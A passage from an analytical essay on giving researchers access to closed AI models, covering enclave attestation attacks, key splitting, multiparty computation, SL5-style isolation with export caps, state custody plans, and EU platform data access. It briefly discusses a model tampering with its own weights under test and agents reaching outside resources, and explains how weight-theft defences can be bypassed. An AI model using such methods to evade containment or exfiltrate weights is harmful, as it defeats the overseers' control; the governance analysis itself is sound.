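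They could use that key to sign a false report for a computer that had no protection. They also passed Nvidia's attestation while running GPU work outside any enclave. A thief could use the same method to pose as an approved host, receive a developer's weights and keep them. Intel has indicated that it cannot fix the memory encryption in current processors with an update. Intel and AMD both exclude physical attacks from the threats their enclaves are meant to stop.

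The attacker needs physical access to the machine, which many people at a data centre have. KU Leuven (2025), announcing a related attack called Battering RAM, listed maintenance staff and government surveillance as possible routes. Some enclave operators have responded to the work of Chuang and colleagues by checking that a machine is in a known, secure data centre, or by accepting only particular processors. For research on closed models, someone would therefore have to inspect the host's building and staff as well as its software.

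AMD's technology, which the 2024 trial used, has had serious problems too. In April 2026, a team at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, an attack that requires no physical access. It lets a malicious host read and change an enclave's memory and forge its attestation reports, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections*. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes another software attack that extracts the secret behind attestation from AMD's first generation of these processors. In September, The Hacker News (2026) reported another attack, DDRop, on both Intel's and AMD's enclaves.

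Enclaves are still useful despite these results, because most of the attacks require a host that cheats deliberately or lets in someone who does. A company would also find it much harder to explain an attack on its own enclave than a carelessly kept log. But an enclave does not make an untrusted host safe. Developers also have more to lose than evaluators, because MLCommons can write new prompts if the old ones leak, but a developer cannot recall leaked weights. Developers are therefore right to demand more of an enclave in another organisation's building than evaluators need from one in Google's.

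### Recording activations in an enclave

The Google pilot was a black-box test, because evaluators saw only the model's answers and not its internals. Work on activations has gone further with open-weight models. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes an experiment by Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, on the enclave service of Tinfoil, McCann-Sayles and Verma's company. Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1, an open-weight model with about 744 billion weights, on eight Nvidia H200 GPUs and recorded its activations with vllm-lens, a free tool from AISI.

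The enclave slowed this work by about a third, but it slowed the same model by only about 7% when the model ran normally. The extra delay comes from the way GPUs receive instructions. Producing one token takes hundreds of separate operations. To save time, the software usually records the whole sequence once and then replays it with a single instruction. The tool that records activations can't copy them during a replay, so it turns replays off. The main processor then has to send each operation separately, and inside an enclave all this traffic crosses an encrypted link.

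McCann-Sayles and Verma published timings that separate the two effects.

| Way of running the model | Outside an enclave | Inside an enclave | Delay due to the enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, with replays | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% |
| Without replays | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% |
| Without replays, recording activations | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% |

Switching off replays slowed the model far more than the enclave did. Recording activations took about 3.5 times as long as normal running without an enclave, and almost 5 times as long with one. As a partial remedy, the post suggests switching off replays only for the layers under study. These are a vendor's figures for its own product, but the slowdown looks bearable for research that doesn't need huge numbers of prompts.

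Because GLM-5.1 is public, the experiment could not show whether a developer's secrets would stay protected. An enclave hides a computation but is designed to release the result. In the Google pilot, only AVERI could decrypt the answers. That was reasonable for text, but if a developer agreed to the same terms for raw activations, it could not check whether the file revealed its model's weights.

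The developer could insist on seeing the file, but then the evaluator would lose its privacy. The parties could instead agree on code that releases only a probe's scores or similar summaries. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a more general version, with a standard interface that provides useful measurements without exposing raw weights and a controlled exit that limits how much anyone can extract. A third body could also check the outputs if both sides trusted it with their secrets. For research on internals, a separate output checker is therefore more useful with an enclave than without one.

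Google's pilot fitted on one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, which can hold at most 40 billion weights at two bytes each. Publishing the hardware therefore gave a clue to the model's size, a fact that McCann-Sayles and Verma consider potentially sensitive. Pour Demain's experiment shows that eight GPUs can work together in an enclave, but Trask and colleagues expect frontier models to need clusters of many machines. They warned in their account of the 2024 trial that the timing of messages between GPUs in such a cluster might leak information about the model.

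Trask and colleagues also suggest that enclaves could make it safer to test models' hacking skills. They write that if a model tampered with its own weights or the software around it, the hash would no longer match and the enclave would halt. The enclave would have to keep measuring its software during the run to detect this, whereas the measurements they describe take place as each component loads. An enclave without a network connection would also have stopped the agents in AISI's July 2026 test from reaching GitHub, but it would have blocked the tools that AISI wanted them to download.

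### Legal agreements and code review

Trask and colleagues concluded that the human work of making legal agreements and reviewing code has replaced computing as the main bottleneck. They put the loss of computing speed at less than 5%, a figure from Nvidia's tests of the H100. But each pair of organisations has to agree on terms, and each side's security staff have to understand what the other wants to run.

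The 2024 trial produced the only detailed timing. Preparing and approving the evaluation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. The computer needed 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, about 4%, to transfer the model and data, run the test and return the results. This fits the conclusion but is very limited evidence, since the participants were testing public material and the timing excluded any legal work beforehand. The 2026 report gives no comparable figures, so it is hard to say whether the agreements took weeks or months.

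Engineering was also a bigger obstacle in 2026 than the conclusion suggests. The participants gave up on making all of Gemini's code open to inspection because the job was too large, and they accepted weaker protection instead. An evaluator that insisted on the full design would have had to wait for Google to do the work.

Some of the human effort should decrease as the process is repeated. Participants in 2024 asked for something like the lock icon in a web browser, which spares users the details of encryption, and Trask and colleagues have adopted it as a long-term goal. The browser icon shows that a connection is secure, but the website may still be dishonest. Similarly, an equivalent for enclaves could show that the approved code ran, but someone would still have to decide whether to approve that code. If one competent body reviewed common research tools and several developers accepted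 its decisions, researchers would not have to repeat the review with each company.

NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, has begun collaborating with OpenMined to run evaluations using PySyft and intends to use the results in voluntary standards. Standard contracts would help as much as standard software. But neither would require a developer to approve a project, so enclaves help evaluators a company already wants to work with more than those it would rather keep out.

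In the 2026 pilot, Google kept the weights, hosted the enclave and agreed to each evaluator. It also supplied the software that ran Gemini, while OpenMined built the tools for submitting and approving code. Both sides approved the code in advance instead of checking its output afterwards, and no outside body oversaw the pilot.

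## Splitting custody of the weights among several holders

In every test of a closed model described so far, the developer has probably kept the weights. The alternative is to split custody among several bodies so that none can use or leak the model alone. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method for splitting a secret this way in 1979. It works very well for a stored model, but a running model is much harder to protect.

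### Splitting a key

The developer can encrypt the weights with a key of about 32 bytes and split the key, rather than the weights, among the holders. Anyone may then store the encrypted file, since it is useless without the key. Splitting only the key saves space, because each share in Shamir's scheme is as large as the secret, and splitting a terabyte of weights directly among five holders would take five terabytes.

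The scheme works because two points determine a straight line, while many lines pass through a single point. Suppose the key is 7, and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. Whoever sets up the scheme picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line y = 7 + 3x. Its heights at x = 1, 2 and 3 are 10, 13 and 16. The arithmetic wraps around at 11, as a clock's does at 12, so the holders receive the shares 10, 2 and 5.

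If the first two holders pool their shares, they can subtract 10 from 2 to get a step of −8, which is the same as 3 on this clock. Going back one step from 10 gives the key, 7, which is the height at x = 0. The first holder alone learns nothing about the key, because each of the 11 possible keys fits a share of 10 with exactly one slope. Without wrapping, the second holder's share would be 13, and they could tell that the key is odd, because two equal whole-number steps always add an even number.

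In a threshold scheme, any k of n holders can rebuild the key, and any smaller group learns nothing about it. To require three holders, the scheme gives each holder one point on a curve with a squared term, which takes three points to determine. Real schemes work the same way but use numbers far too large to guess.

A three-of-five scheme survives two thefts or two absences, because rebuilding the key takes any three shares. Suppose each holder has a 5% chance of losing its share to a thief over some period, independently of the others. The chance that exactly three lose their shares is 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95², or about 0.113%, where 10 is the number of ways to pick three holders from five. Adding the chances of four and five thefts brings the total to about 0.12%. If each holder is also unreachable 5% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that fewer than three are available is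 also about 0.12%, so the available holders can rebuild the key about 99.88% of the time.

| Holders needed | Chance that a thief gets the key | Chance that the holders can rebuild it |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | 23% | 99.99997% |
| Any three of five | 0.12% | 99.88% |
| All five | 0.00003% | 77% |

Requiring all five holders to cooperate makes theft very unlikely, but it locks researchers out almost a quarter of the time. It also lets any one holder block the others permanently by losing its share or refusing to cooperate.

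These figures assume that the holders fail independently, but they may not. If three of the five keep their shares with the same cloud provider, and that provider has a 1% chance of a serious breach, the risk of theft rises from 0.12% to about 1.1%. An outage at the provider would also leave only two shares available. Collusion is worse because three holders can agree to rebuild the key at any time, without any failure, and a government that can give orders to three of them can make them do it.

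Splitting the key protects against theft of the model better than it protects the public from the developer, because the developer had the weights before they were encrypted. Outside holders have to trust that it deleted every other copy, which is very hard to prove.

### Weights in use

A computer normally has to decrypt weights before it can run them. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as the point where ordinary protections fall short. Each time the holders approve an experiment, they rebuild the key on a machine that then has the whole model. If the machine's operator keeps a copy, the operator can run the model again without the holders' approval.

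*CryptoTensors* (2025) describes an encrypted file format for models, designed to defeat a thief who has the file but not the keys. It assumes that a trustworthy service holds the keys and doesn't address how to protect that service. A threshold scheme could replace the service, but it could not protect the decrypted weights in the host's memory.

The most practical answer is to release the key only to a machine that passes attestation. NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities* describes a key service that checks fresh evidence about the processor, the GPU and the software, and withholds the key if anything fails to match. Five custodians could each run this check and send an encrypted share of the key to the same secure enclave. The enclave would rebuild the key in protected memory, run the approved experiment and destroy the key, so no person would see it.

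But all five custodians would rely on the same chip maker's signature, so their checks would not be independent. A forged attestation like the one Chuang and colleagues produced could fool all five at once.

Several proposals try to make the hardware more trustworthy. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers encrypting weights so that only particular chips can decrypt them, which would also make it easier to know where a model is running. It warns that this probably won't withstand physical attacks unless manufacturers harden the chips substantially. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting each chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that enforces rules on the chip's use. A group of states could set those rules by quorum.

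Gekker and colleagues also propose a "secure weight module", a device that would store the weights, do all the computation inside, and offer outsiders only a few fixed functions. They want it to resist attackers who could defeat today's enclaves. To stop users from slowly extracting the model, they suggest returning only the few most likely tokens and withholding the chain of thought. These limits may suit a company serving customers, but they would remove some of the evidence outside researchers need most. A module for research would need functions for recording activations or running probes, and its designers would have to show that these functions don't leak the weights.

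Even ordinary enclaves are some way from routine use with the largest models. Gekker and colleagues describe a substantial gap between demonstrations and production systems, and list practical obstacles such as managing keys at scale and investigating incidents when nobody can look inside the enclave.

### Computing without rebuilding the key

Secure multiparty computation lets the holders compute with the weights without ever decrypting them. Suppose one weight in a model is 3. On the same clock of 11, one holder gets a random 5 and the other gets 9, because 5 + 9 = 14, which wraps around to 3. To multiply the weight by an activation of 2, each holder doubles their own share. The first gets 10, and the second gets 18, which wraps around to 7. These add up to 17, which wraps around to 6, so the holders have the right answer and neither has learned the weight.

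Multiplying a secret weight by a known number is easier than multiplying it by a secret activation, which requires the holders to exchange messages. They need more messages for steps such as the softmax. *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting*, a DeepMind paper by Martic, Leike and colleagues (2018), cited overheads of more than 24 times the computation and more than 16 bytes of messages per multiplication. At that rate, a model with 70 billion weights would need over a terabyte of messages to process one token. The figures are old, and protocols that handle whole blocks of weights together can send much less.

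Computing time still shapes newer designs. *PrivaDE* (2025), a system for judging a dataset's value before buying it, uses secure computation between the buyer and the seller only for the first part of the model. The seller runs the middle part and the buyer runs the last, both unencrypted. This saves time but leaks some information, so the two sides must first review the results of experimental attacks and decide whether they can accept the leak.

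Homomorphic encryption is a related method in which one computer works directly on encrypted numbers. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) explains that the parties could arrange the keys so that they can decrypt a result only by working together. Martic and colleagues put the overhead of homomorphic encryption at more than 1,000 times in computation alone.

Despite its overhead, joint computation suits some research on internals unusually well. For example, the holders could run a researcher's probe on a few hundred prompts and reveal only its scores, so nobody would see the weights or the raw activations. I expect it to be useful for small, sensitive checks long before anyone can run a whole research programme this way.

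### Giving each host different layers

A less resource-intensive approach is to divide the model's layers among several hosts and pass the activations from one to the next. Petals, the volunteer system that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared with NDIF, did this in 2022 so that people with small machines could run a large open-weight model together. Petals did not need to keep the weights secret, because anyone could download all the layers.

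Martic and colleagues had already considered the same design as a way to share control. One party holds the first layer and another holds the rest, so neither can run or train the model alone. The protection depends on how much it would cost one party to replace the layers it lacks. They measured this as the cost of retraining an incomplete model divided by the cost of training the model from scratch. If a model cost $1 billion to train and the ratio is 0.05, a party that lacks one layer can rebuild the model for $50 million.

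Their experiments used image classifiers and game-playing agents. The number of missing weights had little effect on how hard a network was to complete, while the type and position of the missing layer mattered more. Residual networks, in which each layer adds its result to what it received, were easier to complete than others. Most large language models are residual networks, so splitting their weights may protect them less well, though the team didn't test any. The measured retraining effort is only an upper limit, because a cheating holder might find a faster way to retrain.

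The hosts can also learn from the activations they exchange. If one host runs layer 10 and another runs layer 12, together they see everything that enters and leaves layer 11. They could train a replacement for layer 11 on those inputs and outputs, which should be much easier than retraining the layer as part of the whole model. Whoever hosts the early layers could probably work out much of a user's prompt, so an evaluator with secret questions would need to choose that host carefully.

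*SLIP* (2024) addresses a version of this leak. It divides the weights within a layer between a trusted party and an untrusted host, and it warns that the activations sent to the host could reveal the trusted party's share. To prevent this, the trusted party adds a random mask to the activations. If the host's weight is 4 and the activation is 2, the trusted party might add a mask of 5 and send 7. The host multiplies 7 by 4 and returns 28. The trusted party has already computed the product of 4 and the mask, so it subtracts that 20 and gets the correct result, 8.

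The proof covers a host that follows the procedure while trying to learn what it can. But the trusted party has to know the host's weights to prepare the mask, so it knows the whole model. The method would help a developer rent someone else's computer safely, but the developer would still have custody of the whole model.

*Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) addresses a thief who collects the pieces one at a time. In its scheme, participants keep changing their weights so that pieces taken at different times don't work together, while the whole model still computes the same thing. This is possible because different weights can give the same scores, as in the two toy models from the first section. A thief who combined the first multiplier from one (0.5) with the second from the other (1.5) would get a "yes" score of 1.5 instead of 3 for an input of 2.

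This defence assumes that most participants are honest and that no attacker has computing power close to that of the whole group. It could also hinder research. The activation in the toy example changes from 1 to 2, and a probe trained on a large model's activations might stop working when the weights next change. The hosts would have to keep their weights unchanged during an experiment or convert the activations back to a fixed form.

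### Isolated rooms and slow exits

Developers could also keep the weights in one place and make them extremely difficult to take out. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft dated March 2026 and posted in May, sets out this approach. SL5, or Security Level 5, is the highest level on a scale from the research organisation RAND. It means protection that could plausibly stop a top-priority operation by the most capable states, involving about 1,000 experts working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. The nonprofit task force behind the draft wants AI companies to be able to meet this level by 2028 or 2029, and it thanks security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI for contributing.

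The draft puts the weights in "Weight Enclaves", which are isolated groups of machines (not the secure enclaves inside a processor). Each group is in a single building, within a larger network that has no outside connection. All work that needs direct access to the weights happens inside the enclaves, including training, fine-tuning and interpretability research.

Only tested and cryptographically signed code may run in a Weight Enclave, and the draft bans interactive coding there. Researchers exploring a model usually run a few lines of code, look at the result and write a few more. Under these rules, the code for each new idea would have to be tested and signed before they could run it. A mock model would help them write the programs, but they would still have to run them in the enclave to see what the real model does.

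The draft requires two people to authorise sensitive operations on the weights and suggests enforcing this with split cryptographic knowledge, much like a threshold scheme, but both people can work for the developer. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's similar aim of limiting how many people can access the weights alone. These measures make it harder for a single employee to steal a model, but management could still order both employees to approve an operation.

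The draft deals better with flaws that could defeat several safeguards at once. Where its network links two buildings, it calls for at least two encryption devices in a row, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic. Custodians of a split key should likewise avoid relying on the same software or cloud provider.

The most original safeguard is a hardware limit on how fast data can leave, which still holds if an attacker gets past the software undetected. Thiergart and colleagues don't set a figure, because it should depend on the model's size and the threat. If the cap were 10 kilobytes a second and the model had 100 layers that each output 16,384 two-byte numbers per token, exporting every layer's output for one token would take more than five minutes.

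| Data leaving | Size | Time at 10 kilobytes a second |
|---|---|---|
| One two-byte probe score for each of 10,000 prompts | 20 kilobytes | 2 seconds |
| Activations from every layer for one token | 3.3 megabytes | 5.5 minutes |
| Activations from one layer at the last token of 10,000 prompts | 328 megabytes | 9 hours |
| Activations from every layer for one 500-token prompt | 1.6 gigabytes | 1.9 days |
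| The model's weights | 1 terabyte | 3.2 years |
| Activations from every layer for 10,000 such prompts | 16.4 terabytes | 52 years |

The experiment on test awareness would still be possible, because a researcher needs only one layer at a time and could leave the transfer running overnight. The cap would prevent researchers from exporting every activation from a large set of prompts. Thiergart and colleagues admit that the cap works only if the model is much larger than the data that has to leave, and the last row does not meet that condition. They suggest processing results inside and sending out only summaries.

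A cap protects the weights less than the 3.2-year figure suggests. A thief who rounded each two-byte weight to four bits would have a quarter as much data to move, which would take about nine and a half months. A single block of 16,384 by 16,384 weights would take about 15 hours at full precision, so someone still has to check what the data contains. The draft also allows larger transfers on encrypted physical media, so guards have to watch the disks as carefully as the network.

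Outsiders would find a building like this hard to enter. Only people with the highest of five levels of clearance may enter the secure areas without an escort, and two of them must be there at all times. The company's own security chief would certify the building. Thiergart and colleagues themselves ask whether self-certification gives meaningful assurance. Certification by an outside body would be much more convincing.

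### Custody shared among states

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill proposes dividing custody of the weights among governments. Nine founding states would pay companies to build artificial general intelligence, by which he means a system that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Each would, "if technically feasible", hold part of the encrypted weights, which the project could decrypt only if two-thirds of the founders agreed. A footnote in the newsletter version, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, suggests using Shamir's scheme.

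Splitting custody is meant to stop the United States from seizing the project. The US would have 52% of the votes and half of the computing power, but it would need five other founders to unlock the weights, and any four founders could block access. If each state independently has a 5% chance of losing its share, the chance that at least six lose theirs is about one in 870,000.

But the founders are far from independent. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence closely, and they would need only one more founder's share to unlock the weights. The last four rely on the United States for some of their security. The plan also has the usual problem with running models, because once six states have unlocked the weights for use in an American data centre, the United States could keep the machines running and ignore the next vote. MacAskill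 proposes giving every founder access to kill switches for the data centres, but concedes in a footnote that the United States might not accept them. A more acceptable version would let each founder own some of the chips and destroy only its own.

The plan is a work in progress, and MacAskill doesn't currently intend to develop it further. It deals more with control of a powerful system than with research access to it. It would be impractical for six governments to vote on every experiment a university wants to run, so they would have to approve categories of research in advance and let another body handle individual requests.

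In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a US-led project with allied states and companies. One option is to send the complete weights to a licensed company or public agency in each participating country. That company or agency could fine-tune the model and offer access to users there. An international agency would watch for illicit copying, as nuclear inspectors watch for diverted uranium.

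This copies custody instead of splitting it. If nine licensed bodies each had an independent 5% chance of a leak, the chance of at least one leak would be 37%. Belfield makes secure transfer a condition, and strong security could bring each body's risk well below 5%. Copying might also let researchers get access from a licensed body in their own country without needing six governments to agree. But I think the LLaMA leak is a good reason to prefer fewer copies of a dangerous model.

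Other proposals would give states joint control over training. Belfield also describes chips that start a large training run only after all parties approve it cryptographically. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), nobody has built a prototype, and designers still have to decide how to manage the keys and what happens if a signatory doesn't respond. A unanimity rule would be especially vulnerable to an absent signatory, as the 77% figure shows.

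### Who holds the weights today

No frontier developer is publicly known to have given up sole control of its best closed model by sharing the key with outside bodies, though a secret arrangement with a government would be hard to rule out. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* says that the leading laboratories don't release even their older models, partly because they fear that competitors would train on the outputs. The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* notes that OpenAI offers some open-weight models but that American companies focus mostly on closed ones. Publishing the weights of one model doesn't give outsiders any say over another.

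A cloud company that runs a closed model on its own machines is in effect a second custodian of the weights until confidential computing protects them. This adds another place from which the weights could leak, but it doesn't give any outsider the power to refuse the developer's requests. Gekker and colleagues report that Microsoft is working with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic, to bring confidential computing to the models they serve to customers.

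Under the SL5 draft, the developer would keep custody of the weights, host the model, approve the tools, vet the people who enter, check what leaves and oversee the system. MacAskill's plan would divide custody among nine states, host the model in data centres across their territory, leave the tools to contracted companies and give oversight to a board of governments. The plan doesn't cover who would vet outside researchers or check their outputs.

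## Access to platform data: Social Science One and the EU's vetted researchers

In most of the arrangements so far, the developer has decided which outsiders to let in. Social media researchers have more experience with the alternative, in which an independent body chooses the researchers and the company keeps the material. Facebook voluntarily adopted this model in 2018 when it joined the Social Science One project. The EU has since made a version of it compulsory for the largest platforms through Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), its main law on online platforms. Both arrangements leave the company to prepare the data that researchers see, and at Facebook this led to a serious error that went unnoticed for about two years.

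### Independent reviewers, Facebook's data

In early 2018, Facebook was in trouble because Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users from an academic. Facebook needed a way to support research without letting this happen again. The political scientist Gary King and the law professor Nathaniel Persily set up Social Science One that year for this purpose. Their commission of academics worked with Facebook on what data to release, and seven foundations paid for the research. The Social Science Research Council (SSRC), an American nonprofit, ran the competition for grants.

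The selection went roughly as planned. According to Social Science Space's *SSRC, Social Science One Name Social Media Research Grantees* (2019), an international panel of peer reviewers, without input from Facebook, chose among proposals submitted by November 2018. The SSRC had named the first grantees by early May 2019.

The grantees then waited for their data. Facebook told BuzzFeed News that it had nearly 20 employees on the project and that the technical work was harder than it had expected. Facebook also had to settle legal questions, and the project needed privacy methods that did not yet exist for this kind of data. In August 2019 the foundations recommended winding down the project unless, by September 30, Facebook delivered the data it had originally specified. The SSRC paused all its reviews but promised to pay current researchers their full grants whether or not the data arrived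 (Nelson, 2019, *Statement from Social Science Research Council President Alondra Nelson*).

The foundations decided not to extend their support, and the original grant programme wound down at the end of 2019. The Hewlett Foundation, one of the seven, blamed technical and legal complexities. That December, Social Science One's leaders and European advisers complained that Facebook had not provided "anything approaching adequate data access" (*Public statement from the Co-Chairs and European Advisory Committee*). The foundations had very little leverage because their money went to the researchers, so withdrawing it did no more than embarrass Facebook somewhat.

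Social Science One and Facebook carried on without them and released the main dataset in early 2020. King and Persily described it as more than 10 trillion numbers on 38 million web links, each shared publicly by users more than 100 times between January 2017 and July 2019. The dataset estimated how many people had viewed, clicked or shared each link. It broke these figures down by month, country, age and gender and, in the United States, by the political leaning of the Facebook pages people followed (Messing, DeGregorio and colleagues, 2020, *Facebook Privacy-Protected Full URLs Data Set*).

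Exact figures might have identified someone from a single click on an obscure link in a small country. Facebook therefore used differential privacy, which adds a random number to each count. The random numbers are large enough that nobody can tell with any confidence whether the data include a particular action, such as one person's click.

This affects small groups much more than large ones. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 40 and ten people in a group clicked a link. The dataset might show 55 clicks, or minus 30. Across 10,000 such groups, the true total is 100,000 clicks and the noise is only about 4,000, because most of the positive and negative errors cancel. The real dataset had about 260,000 numbers per link, so many of them must have described tiny groups. Researchers could use it to study broad patterns, but not the readers of one minor website in one town.

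### The missing half

On September 10, 2021, Facebook announced that it had accidentally excluded US users with no detectable political leanings from the data it had given researchers, according to *Addendum to: Research note: Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*. These users made up about half of its American users. Researchers had been using the data for two years and had based numerous studies of misinformation on them, according to The New York Times' *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (2021).

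An omission like this biases the sample as well as shrinking it. Suppose false stories make up 4% of the links that politically engaged users click and 1% of the links that everyone else clicks. If the two groups are the same size and click equally often, the true figure for the country is 2.5%, but a dataset with only the first group shows 4%, and adding more links or months of data from that group would not correct the error.

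Fabio Giglietto, a professor at the University of Urbino, found that the data Facebook gave researchers did not match its own "Widely Viewed Content Report", according to Tech Newsday's *Facebook Provides Researchers Probing Site Incomplete Data* (2021). Facebook had started publishing that report only a few weeks earlier.

Before then, outsiders had almost nothing to compare the data with. A count that was half the true figure could look plausible, and only Facebook knew the true totals. The noise added for differential privacy also kept volunteers, by design, from checking whether Facebook had counted their own clicks. Even researchers looking for bias in the dataset missed the error. The addendum corrects a study, published weeks before Facebook's announcement, of the bias caused by excluding links with fewer than 100 public shares. The researchers knew about that exclusion because Facebook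 had disclosed it publicly.

Someone with access to Facebook's systems could have caught the mistake by comparing the number of American users the dataset covered with the number of American accounts. The peer reviewers had no such access, and checking the data was not their job. Their independence kept Facebook from choosing friendly researchers but did not ensure that the data were correct.

### Applying for internal data in the EU

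Article 40 applies to online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, about 25 in all, including shopping and pornography sites. Researchers who want public data, such as posts and like counts, apply to the company. Those who want internal data, such as what individual users saw or the results of the company's experiments on its algorithm, apply to a Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator for the DSA. The European Commission set out the procedure for internal data in a delegated act (detailed rules that supplement a law), which took effect in October 2025.

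A researcher first has to work out what data to ask for, without knowing what the company has. The act requires companies to publish catalogues of their data, but the European Commission says in the act's recitals that these need not be exhaustive and that researchers may request data the catalogues leave out. Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS said in a September 2026 talk that the catalogues are so far underdeveloped and highly superficial, according to Bruns's summary in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026).

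The researcher then applies through an online portal, either to the coordinator in their own country or to the one in the country where the company has its EU base. The coordinator in the company's country always makes the final decision. That country was Ireland for 15 of 25 services, according to the *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025) by Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator. Coimisiún na Meán therefore decides most applications.

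Catalina Goanta and Anda Iamnitchi were on a team from two Dutch universities that applied on the day the portal opened, October 28, 2025. They wanted to know whether paid influencers and live streams had unfairly amplified candidates on TikTok in Romania's 2024 presidential election. They asked for public posts that TikTok's research interface did not reliably return, and for internal material such as reports of rule-breaking content and the guidelines moderators follow. Two members of the team had taken part in a pilot project on how Article 40 should work.

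Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) report in *If at first you don’t succeed* that the Irish regulator rejected the application about 80 working days later, on February 19, 2026. The table compares their account with the seven conditions in Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*.

| Condition | The regulator's objection |
|---|---|
| Affiliation with a research organisation | Supporting documents were not in English or Irish |
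| Independence from commercial interests | Not explained in enough detail |
| Disclosure of funding | None reported |
| Data security and confidentiality | Not sufficiently proven |
| Data and time frames necessary and proportionate | Not sufficiently justified |
| Contribution to understanding systemic risks in the EU | None reported |
| Free publication of the results | Unclear what the team could publish without breaching data protection |

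The first objection looks petty, since nobody seriously doubted that the applicants worked at universities. They had sent their documents to the Dutch coordinator, but its assessment was only a non-binding opinion for the Irish coordinator. Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blame themselves, because they had treated the application like a grant proposal when it was a legal request that had to withstand a challenge in court. They now advise researchers to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. This could add months, given that Lavinda's university had not answered a much simpler question after 18 days.

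If the coordinator approves an application, it sends the company a formal request for the data. The company then has 15 days to ask for changes, on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that providing them would seriously endanger the security of its service or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must also propose another way to give access. The coordinator rules on the objection, and the company can seek mediation or appeal to a court, according to a legal guide on Mondaq.

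The coordinator also decides how the researcher will work with the data. It may require a secure processing environment, where researchers analyse the data on a controlled system instead of receiving a file. Companies publish the arrangements they would prefer, but the coordinator doesn't have to accept them. It can end access if the researcher stops meeting the conditions. On paper, these terms are much better for outsiders than those of embedded evaluation, under which Anthropic makes the decisions on access, though METR can complain about them.

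### Forty-nine applications and no approvals

Coordinators had received 49 applications by May 19, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). A Commission official said that week that no researcher had yet obtained data (Brandstätter, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, 2026). On September 16, more than ten months after the portal opened, Weller told the conference that coordinators had not yet approved any applications.

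The platforms had not yet had a chance to object to any application, because a company can object only after a coordinator has approved one. Every application up to then had therefore failed or stalled at the independent vetting stage. Weller said that coordinators go through several rounds of questions with researchers before they consider approval. Some of the delay should be temporary, because the earliest applicants had to write their proposals before the regulators published guidance. The dependence on one Irish regulator will last longer, and Harrington and Vermeulen's warning about relying on a single body for access to AI models applies here too.

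Nobody yet knows how the later steps will work in practice. Platforms could claim trade secrets in almost every case, and coordinators would have to judge those claims while knowing much less about the systems than the companies do. According to The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026), the Commission began a wider evaluation of the DSA on December 4, 2026 and aims to finish by November 2027, so major changes to the law probably won't come soon.

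### When the platform does the vetting

Platforms judge applications for public data themselves, with no independent vetting body, and a researcher's chances have depended heavily on which company they wanted to study. According to Bruns, TikTok approved about three quarters of the applications it received, while X (formerly Twitter) rejected about three quarters. The Commission's investigation of X put its acceptance rate even lower, at 4.7%.

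X's restrictions are hard to justify on security grounds. Marsh and Seiling (2026) point out in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* that anyone could pay $5,000 a month for access equivalent to what X offered researchers. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million under the DSA, including €40 million for its failures on researcher access.

Researchers have also gone to court. On February 17, 2026, a Berlin court ordered X to give Democracy Reporting International, a nonprofit, free access to public data until the end of June for a study of risks around Hungary's elections. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) explains that the ruling lets researchers sue in the country where they are based. The nonprofit had lost an earlier case about German elections because the court thought it had waited too long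 to sue. Researchers must enforce their right to data within a month or two, against a company with far more lawyers, so it will mostly help those with legal support.

In July the Commission accepted X's promises to provide free access, speed up its vetting and allow eligible researchers to collect public data automatically. The Commission has disclosed few details. In *X's Data Access Remedies Are a Win for Researchers*, Samuel (2026) worries that X made the promises only to avoid daily penalties. He notes that X had not directly granted access to anyone whose application appears in an independent tracker. The tracker relies on researchers to report their own experiences, so it may overrepresent those who were frustrated.

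Researchers who gain access may still receive incomplete data. Stravato Emes (2026), in *Why Better Platform Data Won’t Show Regulators What They Need to See*, summarises studies in which research interfaces omitted about half of the content users saw on Instagram's Explore feed and a quarter of the videos on TikTok's For You feed. According to *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026), platforms' discretion over the data comes partly from the rules, which let them decide which formats, types of account and historical records to include.

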